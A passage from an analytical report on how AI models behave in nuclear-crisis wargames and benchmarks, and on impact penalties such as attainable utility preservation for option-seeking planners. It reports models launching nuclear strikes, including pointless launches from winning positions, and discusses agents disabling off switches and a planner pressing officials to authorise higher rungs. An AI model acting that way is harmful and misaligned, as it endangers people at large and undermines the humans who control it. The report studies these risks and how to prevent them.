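Having an advantage did not reliably lead a model to climb the escalation ladder. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 had 57 percent of the two sides' combined nuclear power in the open-ended games but lost all four of those games against other models. It rarely went beyond nuclear alerts and deployments. He concludes that an advantage doesn't help the stronger side if the opponent doesn't expect that side to use it.

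The 57 percent figure probably doesn't apply to all four games. It matches State Alpha's share at full strength, but in at least one open-ended game Claude refers to GPT-5.2 as "State B" in its notes. Alpha, which had more warheads and more accurate ones, won 10 of the 18 games between different models. If each state had an even chance of winning, Alpha would win at least 10 about 41 percent of the time. Alpha also had weaker conventional forces and always played the aggressor, so the games don't isolate the effect of its nuclear advantage.

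Jensen and colleagues built NDM Bench, a benchmark of 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, with real countries as the decision-makers. They gave each of eight models every version of every scenario five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model recommends no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), the company's summary of a benchmark it built with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. The models thus recommended nuclear options more often to the weaker state, which is much further from escalation dominance. This makes some sense, because a weak state has few other threats that a strong one would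 take seriously. Scale AI says the benchmark can't determine whether such gaps come from bias or from real differences between the situations.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, describes a much clearer case of dominance, which fits RAND's definition more completely than most real conflicts would. Two invented nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource by choosing a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and if it launches, it eliminates Beta and wins without retaliation.

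Touchent scripted the first nine rounds and asked each model only for Alpha's move in the tenth and final round. By then, Alpha has already armed its weapons. Alpha holds 10 percent of the resource to Beta's 55 in one version, 30 percent to Beta's 30 in another, and 55 percent to Beta's 10 in a third. The prompt describes an academic game, includes a statement that the model's leadership expects it to win, and does not mention civilians or morality. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 30 runs that ended in a launch.

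| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Ahead: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 / 90 | 93 / 17 | 40 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 / 0 | 33 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 13 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 / 97 | 88 / 97 | 79 / 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 |
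| Mistral Large 3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 / 93 | 100 / 87 | 100 / 97 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 / 93 | 83 / 93 | 100 / 87 |

Most of the models used their dominance nearly every time. GPT-5.2, which had been very reluctant in the open-ended crises, launched in every English run. Claude Opus launched in 90 percent of the English runs when it was losing and in none when it was level or ahead, so dominance alone did not lead it to launch.

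The launches from a winning position are the strangest, because they did nothing to advance the goal set in the prompt. A side takes more of the resource only if its level is higher than its opponent's, and Beta can't go above 8. Alpha was already ahead, so it could have chosen 8 and been certain to stay ahead. Claude Sonnet justified one such launch by saying that it "eliminates all residual risk", but choosing 8 would have carried no risk of losing.

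These launches can't be a way of keeping options open either, because nobody moves after the tenth round. As on the ladder with a deadline, options are worth nothing without time to use them.

The script also prevents dominance from making the rival back down, which is the main benefit strategists expect from it. Touchent fixed Beta's moves in advance, so Beta carries on even though it knows Alpha has armed. The study therefore shows how often a model will use its dominance when its rival doesn't back down, but not whether the model could have won by threatening a launch.

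### Deadlines, objectives and training text

The largest change in Payne's games came with deadlines. GPT-5.2's highest level in a game had a median of 175 when there was no deadline, the level at which a state moves tactical nuclear weapons forward. The median rose to 900 in games with a deadline, halfway between a threat against major cities and a final warning. In a contest for mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and argued for using nuclear weapons because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

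Payne suggests that restraint "preserves optionality" as long as there is always another turn, which is the closest his paper comes to the argument of the power-seeking theorems. But the same games also fit a simpler explanation, that GPT-5.2 had two goals, winning and avoiding nuclear war, and could pursue both until the deadline, when it had to choose.

Payne puts most weight on a third explanation, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, people rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers of the kind they rate highly. This may have made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate unless it faced certain defeat. Even then, GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, and it described its strikes as limited to military targets. Payne can't confirm that this training is the cause because he is outside OpenAI.

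He also can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The open-ended games concerned an alliance's confidence in its leader or a rising power's challenge to an established one. The games with deadlines involved a winner-takes-all contest for minerals, an expected nuclear first strike, a plot to overthrow the government, and a military standoff. The first-strike briefing said that success required "decisive nuclear action", and the one on the overthrow said that "all options must be considered". Gemini made its one deliberate choice of all-out war after reading the first-strike briefing. Such sentences might lead a model to escalate even without a deadline.

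The accidents make the peaks harder to interpret. At nuclear levels, each action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of going one to three rungs higher than the model intended, and this happened at least once in 18 of the 21 games. GPT-5.2's results include two all-out wars that it didn't choose, so some of the other peaks may include accidents too.

Under another rule, strategic threats gained no more territory than lesser nuclear threats until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A model that inferred this would have had a reason to cross the tactical threshold so that its later threats would have their full effect. Twenty-one games are too few to show how much each of these features contributed.

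In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that escalation depends more on the design of the game than on the model. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and ran a wargame in which models led two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. At first the models set their own agendas and described their moves freely. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.

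The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players avoided war again, this time without any demonstrations. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

Red's new weapons gave it more ways to fight and shifted the balance slightly in its favour, but it didn't escalate. This is the only result here that bears directly on the difference between being able to escalate and choosing to, and it goes against the idea that a model will escalate simply because it can. However, it rests on only a few runs. League and Dawson also point out that their game differs from Payne's in at least two ways, the free choice of moves and the lack of set goals, and they don't know which one prevented escalation.

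In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) offer a rival explanation, which blames the models' training text. Strategists such as Schelling and Kahn wrote a great deal about threats and resolve, but few people have written about how to end a war after limited nuclear use or how to tolerate defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would therefore learn from the threats and miss most of the doubts.

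Payne's paper links training on human feedback to restraint, but Panda and Reddie say that he traces escalation to it. The mistake doesn't affect their own argument, which concerns the earlier stage of training on text.

Touchent's results are the best evidence that training text matters. All three Claude models and Gemini Pro launched less often in Japanese in at least one version of the game, whereas a planner working out the best move from the rules would launch equally often in every language. The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. When Claude Sonnet was ahead and the prompt was in English, it launched in 37 percent of runs if told to reason in Japanese and 93 percent if told to reason in English.

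In Japanese, Claude also brought up civilian deaths, which the prompt never mentioned. Touchent connects this to how Japanese writers remember the atomic bombings, though no one can check that without the training data. Claude Opus translated the prompts, so differences in wording could account for part of the effect. The instruction to reason in English was enough to raise Sonnet's launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, which is a reason for caution about treating any single rate as a fact about the model.

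Training text can't be the whole explanation. Five of the nine models launched at high rates in both languages, and some of them must also have learned from Japanese text. Text alone also doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.2 was restrained in one crisis and ready for nuclear war in another, unless something in the crisis determines which parts of that text the model draws on.

Most plausibly, an objective gives a model a reason to escalate, and its training affects how far it goes. League and Dawson put too much weight on objectives when they suggest that escalation depends on the game's objectives and "not model disposition". With the same instruction to win from the same losing position, GPT-5.2 launched in every English run and Claude Haiku in 10 percent. In one of Payne's scenarios, about an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while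 Claude and Gemini reached strategic threats in a 16-turn game.

A model that climbs because it was told to win resembles the planner with a known goal on the one-way ladder, which leaves rung 0 to reach that goal and gives up options by climbing. If League and Dawson are right about objectives, the escalation in these games may have little to do with keeping options open.

Models escalated less in NDM Bench than in the crisis games. Jensen and colleagues found that the share of escalation responses choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM-4.7, and nearly all of GLM's were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its responses, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 percent. Each response is a single recommendation, so these rates are better compared with the rate per decision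 in Payne's games, which was at most 11 percent, than with his 95 percent figure, which counts whole games.

Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of pressure by adding sentences to some of the benchmark's prompts saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. According to Scale AI, these sentences never changed the rate of nuclear options by more than roughly 8 percentage points, and for five of the eight models the difference could have been due to chance. If alarming language has such a small effect on a single recommendation, it may not fully explain what happened in the deadline games, where losing on the final turn was irreversible.

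*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also describes simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common results were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage. Payne's games all produced a winner, whereas a game that allows a stalemate lets players stop escalating without either side winning.

All the models named in these studies were available by early 2026, and their successors may behave differently. The models in NDM Bench were also inconsistent, on average giving the same answer in all five runs to only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. A model with a strong, stable preference for keeping options open should be more consistent than that, at least when one choice plainly leaves more of them open.

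### An experiment on option-seeking

None of the studies covered here isolates option-seeking, which would require changing how many courses of action remain open after a move while keeping everything else the same. In Payne's games, a move higher up the ladder also won territory. Touchent and Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision with no later moves. In League and Dawson's game, Red's new weapons added options but also changed the military balance.

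League and Dawson propose running one fixed version of one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether the model picks moves from a menu and whether the game gives it a goal. A test of option-seeking could start from this design, keeping the model and the crisis fixed while varying what the model can still do on each rung.

Suppose a model advises a government in a crisis that will last several turns. It must first decide whether to stay on its present rung or move up one, and it can't reverse the move. The briefing lists the peace settlements that the government could still reach from each rung. Both choices carry the same losses and chance of success, and the rival will behave the same way in either case, so climbing can't serve as a form of commitment. On the next turn, the government will choose its goal at random from the full list of settlements, and the model will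 then have to pursue it.

In one version, moving up leaves six settlements open and staying leaves only three of those six. Moving up therefore guarantees that the model can reach the settlement the government chooses, while staying gives it only an even chance. Another version swaps the two rungs, so that moving up closes off three of the six settlements. The table shows what three kinds of model would do in these two versions and two others.

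| Version | Keeps options to serve a later goal | Values options for their own sake | Prefers to escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six settlements open after moving up, three after staying | Moves up | Moves up | Moves up |
| Three open after moving up, six after staying | Stays | Stays | Moves up |
| Six after moving up, three after staying, but the government has already chosen one that both rungs allow | No preference | Moves up | Moves up |
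| Six after moving up, three after staying, and eight after staying and building new forces | Builds the forces | Builds the forces | Moves up |

The comparison between the first two versions matters most. A model that moves up equally often in both isn't responding to the number of options, even if it writes a lot about freedom of action. The version with a known goal separates the two meanings of "option-maximising planner" introduced at the start of this report, because the extra settlements are useless once the government has decided what it wants. The version with new forces tests whether a model will acquire the means to fight at a higher rung without moving up to it, as the one-player ladder predicts.

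A model might also prefer the longer list simply because it is longer. To test this, the researcher could make the three extra settlements copies of one treaty signed in different cities. They would lengthen the list without giving the government much more to choose from. If the model still moved up as often, it would be responding to the number of entries.

The same choice should also be tested in a setting without a war, such as a firm deciding which of two sites to build on. If a model chose whichever site left more options open, but escalated in the crisis regardless of how many options that left, the escalation would more likely come from what the model had learned about crises from its training text than from a general preference for options.

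Such a test would need more runs than most of these studies had. A researcher would need about 170 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 50 to 65 percent in the rate of moving up the ladder. With 30 runs of each version, the number in each cell of Touchent's table, the rate would have to rise by about 34 points for the researcher to have the same chance of detecting it.

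The runs should also cover many differently worded crises, because repeating one prompt can give a precise answer that is still wrong. League and Dawson make the same point about repeated runs of one model, which they compare to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Jensen and colleagues averaged the answers within each scenario before comparing models, so that a scenario with many prompts didn't count for more than the others.

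## Penalising a planner for gaining power

If a planner might escalate to gain options, its designers can make it pay for gaining them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a way to do this before the power-seeking theorems appeared. In their method, attainable utility preservation or AUP, the designer gives the planner a set of auxiliary goals alongside its real one. For each possible action, the planner works out how well it could pursue every auxiliary goal afterwards, and how well it could pursue them if it did nothing instead. It pays a penalty for any difference:

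R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the planner's ordinary reward, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest discounted reward the planner could earn on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and Σ sums over the auxiliary goals. The division expresses the penalty as a proportion of what the planner could achieve after doing nothing, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

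Designers can't list everything they want a planner to leave alone, but serious damage tends to get in the way of many goals at once. A planner that keeps a range of unrelated goals attainable will therefore probably keep the right one attainable too, even if nobody has specified it. The penalty covers gains in the planner's ability to achieve these goals as well as losses, because gains can come from becoming harder to control. For example, if doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the off switch makes almost every goal easier to achieve.

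### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and his co-authors tested AUP in five gridworlds, tiny worlds made of squares. In each, the agent could do something its designers wouldn't want: wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable an off switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back to break, or block a pallet on its way to someone. The AUP agent had 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and no information about what counted as damage. With a perfect model of its world, it avoided all five mistakes. An agent without the penalty made the first three.

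SafeLife is a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules and a small disturbance can spread. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used SafeLife to test a penalised agent with only one auxiliary goal. Turner reports in his dissertation that on three tasks this agent caused 27.8, 63 and 39 percent as many side effects as an agent without the penalty. On a fourth task, it caused about 75 percent as many.

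These results show that a crude penalty can prevent a good deal of accidental damage, but none of the gridworlds contains an opponent trying to defeat the agent.

### AUP on the ladder

Suppose the planner on the five-rung, one-way ladder has five auxiliary goals, one for each rung. Each goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the planner spends on its rung. With a discount factor close to 1, short delays hardly matter, so each goal is either fully attainable or lost.

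Climbing from peace to rung 1 makes one of the five goals unattainable, so the penalty is λ/5. The penalties for the later climbs are λ/4, λ/3 and λ/2, because each climb removes one goal from a smaller total.

AUP also penalises a step that would let the planner dictate terms. Suppose the planner is on rung 2, with three goals left, and a new weapon would force its rival to accept whichever rung the planner chose, including peace. The weapon would make two lost goals attainable again, so the penalty would be two thirds of λ. But an ordinary peace agreement that reopened the two lower rungs would incur the same penalty. Designers could choose auxiliary goals that treat the two cases differently, but they would then have to specify what they value, which is the difficulty they were trying to avoid, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers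 to Avoid Negative Side Effects*.

The penalty depends on lost options, regardless of how violent a rung is. If the planner can move freely among rungs 0 to 3, it incurs almost no penalty for going to rung 3, because it can still reach every other rung from there.

If the nuclear threshold is the only one-way step on Kahn's 44-rung ladder, crossing it makes 20 of the 44 auxiliary goals unattainable and incurs a penalty of 0.45λ. This is a much clearer warning than the drop in the planner's POWER, which is less than 0.02 at the same step. But if each auxiliary goal instead gave every rung a random reward, the penalty would average about 0.018λ, almost as small as the drop in POWER.

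Choosing λ is also hard. In most of the gridworlds, the agent earned a reward of 1 once, for reaching its destination, and a λ above 1 stopped it from going there. On the ladder, the planner is penalised once for a climb but collects the reward at every later step. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.67, the default in the gridworlds, the planner would make the first climb for a gain of about 0.0014 per step. λ would have to be about 124 to deter that climb as strongly as a continuing penalty of 0.25 does.

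Designers can start with a very high λ and lower it until the planner does its job. Naiff and Goel warn in *Low-impact agency* (2023) that the planner may go abruptly from useless to harmful, and that its designers may not foresee harm that takes a long time to appear.

### When doing nothing means losing

AUP has a more serious problem when a rival attacks. Suppose the planner is at peace, and a rival has begun an attack that will cause all-out war at the next step unless the planner stops it. If the planner does nothing, only one of the five auxiliary goals stays attainable. If it defends itself and keeps the peace, all five do. The defence therefore changes whether four goals are attainable. AUP divides that four by the one goal that would have stayed attainable without the defence, so the penalty is 4λ.

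The penalty for defending itself is 20 times the penalty for the first climb in peacetime. Whatever λ is, the defence therefore has to add 20 times as much to the planner's own goal as the climb would have to in order to justify its penalty. With λ at 124, the planner would never defend itself, because the penalty would be 496 and it could gain at most 99 from peace. A more destructive attack would raise the penalty further, because it leaves a smaller number to divide by.

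If the planner can go straight to all-out war, it incurs no penalty for doing so, because all-out war and doing nothing leave the same single goal attainable. A planner that wrongly expected an attack could therefore strike first without penalty.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes this kind of failure in a more ordinary setting. An agent is driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues consider the lack of a safe baseline an open problem for every task that needs continuous control.

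The flaw is hard to remove because the comparison with doing nothing is meant to stop an agent from preventing events it didn't cause. An agent that tries to preserve its future options has a reason to take food from a person who is eating it, since it can't use the food later if the person finishes it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) call this interference in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. To avoid it, they use a baseline that represents what happens by default, even if the default is bad. But a rival's attack is also an event the planner didn't cause, so the comparison penalises the planner for defending itself. A planner with the right goal might still defend itself and accept the penalty, but AUP is meant for cases in which the designers may have got the goal wrong.

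Adjusting λ automatically doesn't solve the problem either. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models. It raises λ, the penalty's weight, after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a safe one. In the paper's tests, weaker overseers restrained a deliberately misaligned coding agent, and the rate of violations stayed close to the chosen target. But the method's guarantee requires that enough caution eventually eliminates harm, which isn't true if the cautious choice is to do nothing during an attack. The guarantee also limits only the average rate of harm over a long period, and there may be no chance to adjust λ after a nuclear war.

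### Other baselines and one-sided penalties

Designers could instead compare the planner's options with those it had when they switched it on. The planner would then receive no penalty for defending the peace, and a penalty of 0.8λ at every step if it lost to the attack. But it would also receive no penalty for gaining the power to dictate terms, because that only restores the options it started with. In the gridworlds, the agent with this baseline also blocked the pallet. In an international rivalry, such a planner would have a reason to resist any change that affected its options, including an alliance between two of its neighbours.

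Another baseline is the world as it would be if the planner had never acted. This works well on the one-way ladder in peacetime, where the penalty is λ/5 per rung at every step, so a λ of 1.25 has the same effect as the earlier deduction of 0.25 per rung. But after a successful defence, the baseline is all-out war, because that is where inaction would have led. The planner is then penalised 4λ per step for having more options than it would have in that war, and it can end the penalty only by starting the war itself. The gridworld agents with this baseline similarly rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt.

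Experts could also write a safe default policy, such as repelling attacks on the country's own territory and otherwise doing nothing. In the model, this removes the penalty for defence and keeps the penalty for the first climb. But someone would have to decide in advance whether repelling an attack includes bombing the launch sites, or striking first when the warning seems reliable.

Designers can also change which differences they penalise. If they penalise only gains, the irreversible climb from peace incurs no penalty, because the planner only loses options by climbing. The defence still incurs a penalty of 4λ. Naiff and Goel add that an agent can avoid a penalty on gains by having another system act for it, whereas a penalty on losses doesn't have this particular weakness.

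If designers penalise only losses, the planner can defend itself freely. The penalty still applies when it climbs the escalation ladder, but not when it acquires the weapon that lets it dictate terms. The gridworld agent that was given this penalty disabled its off switch.

The table gives each penalty as a multiple of λ. Those in the last column recur for as long as the difference lasts.

| Action | Any change from doing nothing | Losses only | Gains only | Any change from the starting state |
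|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb from peace to rung 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gain the power to dictate terms on rung 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Stop the attack | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Do nothing during the attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Comparing against the starting state handles the attack well, but it gives the planner a reason to interfere with its neighbours. Penalising only losses therefore looks like the best of these options for a planner in a conflict, as long as people can protect the off switch another way.

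### Charging for height or removing rungs

Designers could avoid auxiliary goals and penalise the planner directly for its height on the ladder, as in the earlier model with a penalty of 0.25 per rung. This handles the attack correctly, because the penalty is 0.25 per step for a defence at rung 1 and 1 for all-out war. The planner therefore has a reason to defend itself at the lowest rung that works.

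A penalty for being high on the escalation ladder doesn't depend on who started the conflict and needs no baseline. But it does need an agreed measure of height, which Kahn's ladder doesn't quite provide. The planner might also give in to every demand, because conceding keeps it low on the ladder.

The other simple measure is to remove the higher rungs from the planner's menu, so that only humans can authorise them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) similarly uses a constraint to rule out unacceptable actions before the system's own objective chooses among the rest. The planner can't choose a removed rung however large its reward, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. A high enough penalty has the same effect as removal. On the ladder, a penalty of 1 already rules out all-out war, because no rung has a reward above 1.

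Krakovna and colleagues think that constraints work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but that they are too inflexible as a general rule against side effects. Nuclear use is a good candidate for a constraint, since Kahn chose that threshold for its clarity. Lower rungs are less suitable because people disagree about where they begin.

The table compares the two measures, with rungs 3 and 4 removed from the menu. The last column shows how much the forces for those rungs would improve the average result, after costs, for a planner at peace that doesn't yet know its goal.

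| Measure | Goals that favour leaving peace | Goals that favour rung 3 or 4 | Value of forces for rungs 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 0.083 |
| Cost of 0.25 per rung | 34% | 0.9% | 0.0006 |
| Rungs 3 and 4 removed | 67% | 0% | 0 |
| Both | 33% | 0% | 0 |

A restricted menu alone does little to keep the planner at peace, because the planner can still climb to the highest rung it is allowed. The height cost has a much larger effect at the bottom of the ladder. It also makes the forces for rungs 3 and 4 almost worthless to a planner with no rival, even though owning them carries no penalty, because the planner would use them so rarely.

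If the planner has a rival, its forces may still help it win concessions without climbing the ladder. If the rival knows about the height cost, it will expect the planner to stay low on the ladder, which also weakens the incentive to gain forces for this purpose.

AUP has a less predictable effect on the incentive to acquire the means for every rung. If the planner can build the forces only now, building them adds two attainable goals to the existing three and incurs a penalty of two thirds of λ. If it can build them at any time, the penalty nearly vanishes, because each Qᵢ already includes the option of building them later. The gridworld agent had a similar problem with its off switch, and its designers solved it by comparing what would happen several steps later, when the agent would already be shut down. That doesn't help here, because a planner that waited several steps could still build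 the forces.

With a restricted menu, the forces are worthless to the planner only if it is certain that humans will never authorise the higher rungs. If it expects an even chance of authorisation whatever its goal turns out to be, the forces are worth about 0.042, half their original value. Without a height cost, a planner that knows its goal has a 40 percent chance of preferring rung 3 or 4. If it does, it has a reason to persuade officials to let it climb. The AI systems in the fictional flash war between China and the United States couldn't authorise lethal action either, but leaders followed their advice.

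A restricted menu still lets the government buy the forces for the usable replies that Fitzsimmons recommended, without giving the planner the power to use them. To keep the planner from influencing these purchases, officials would also have to decide on them without relying on its advice.
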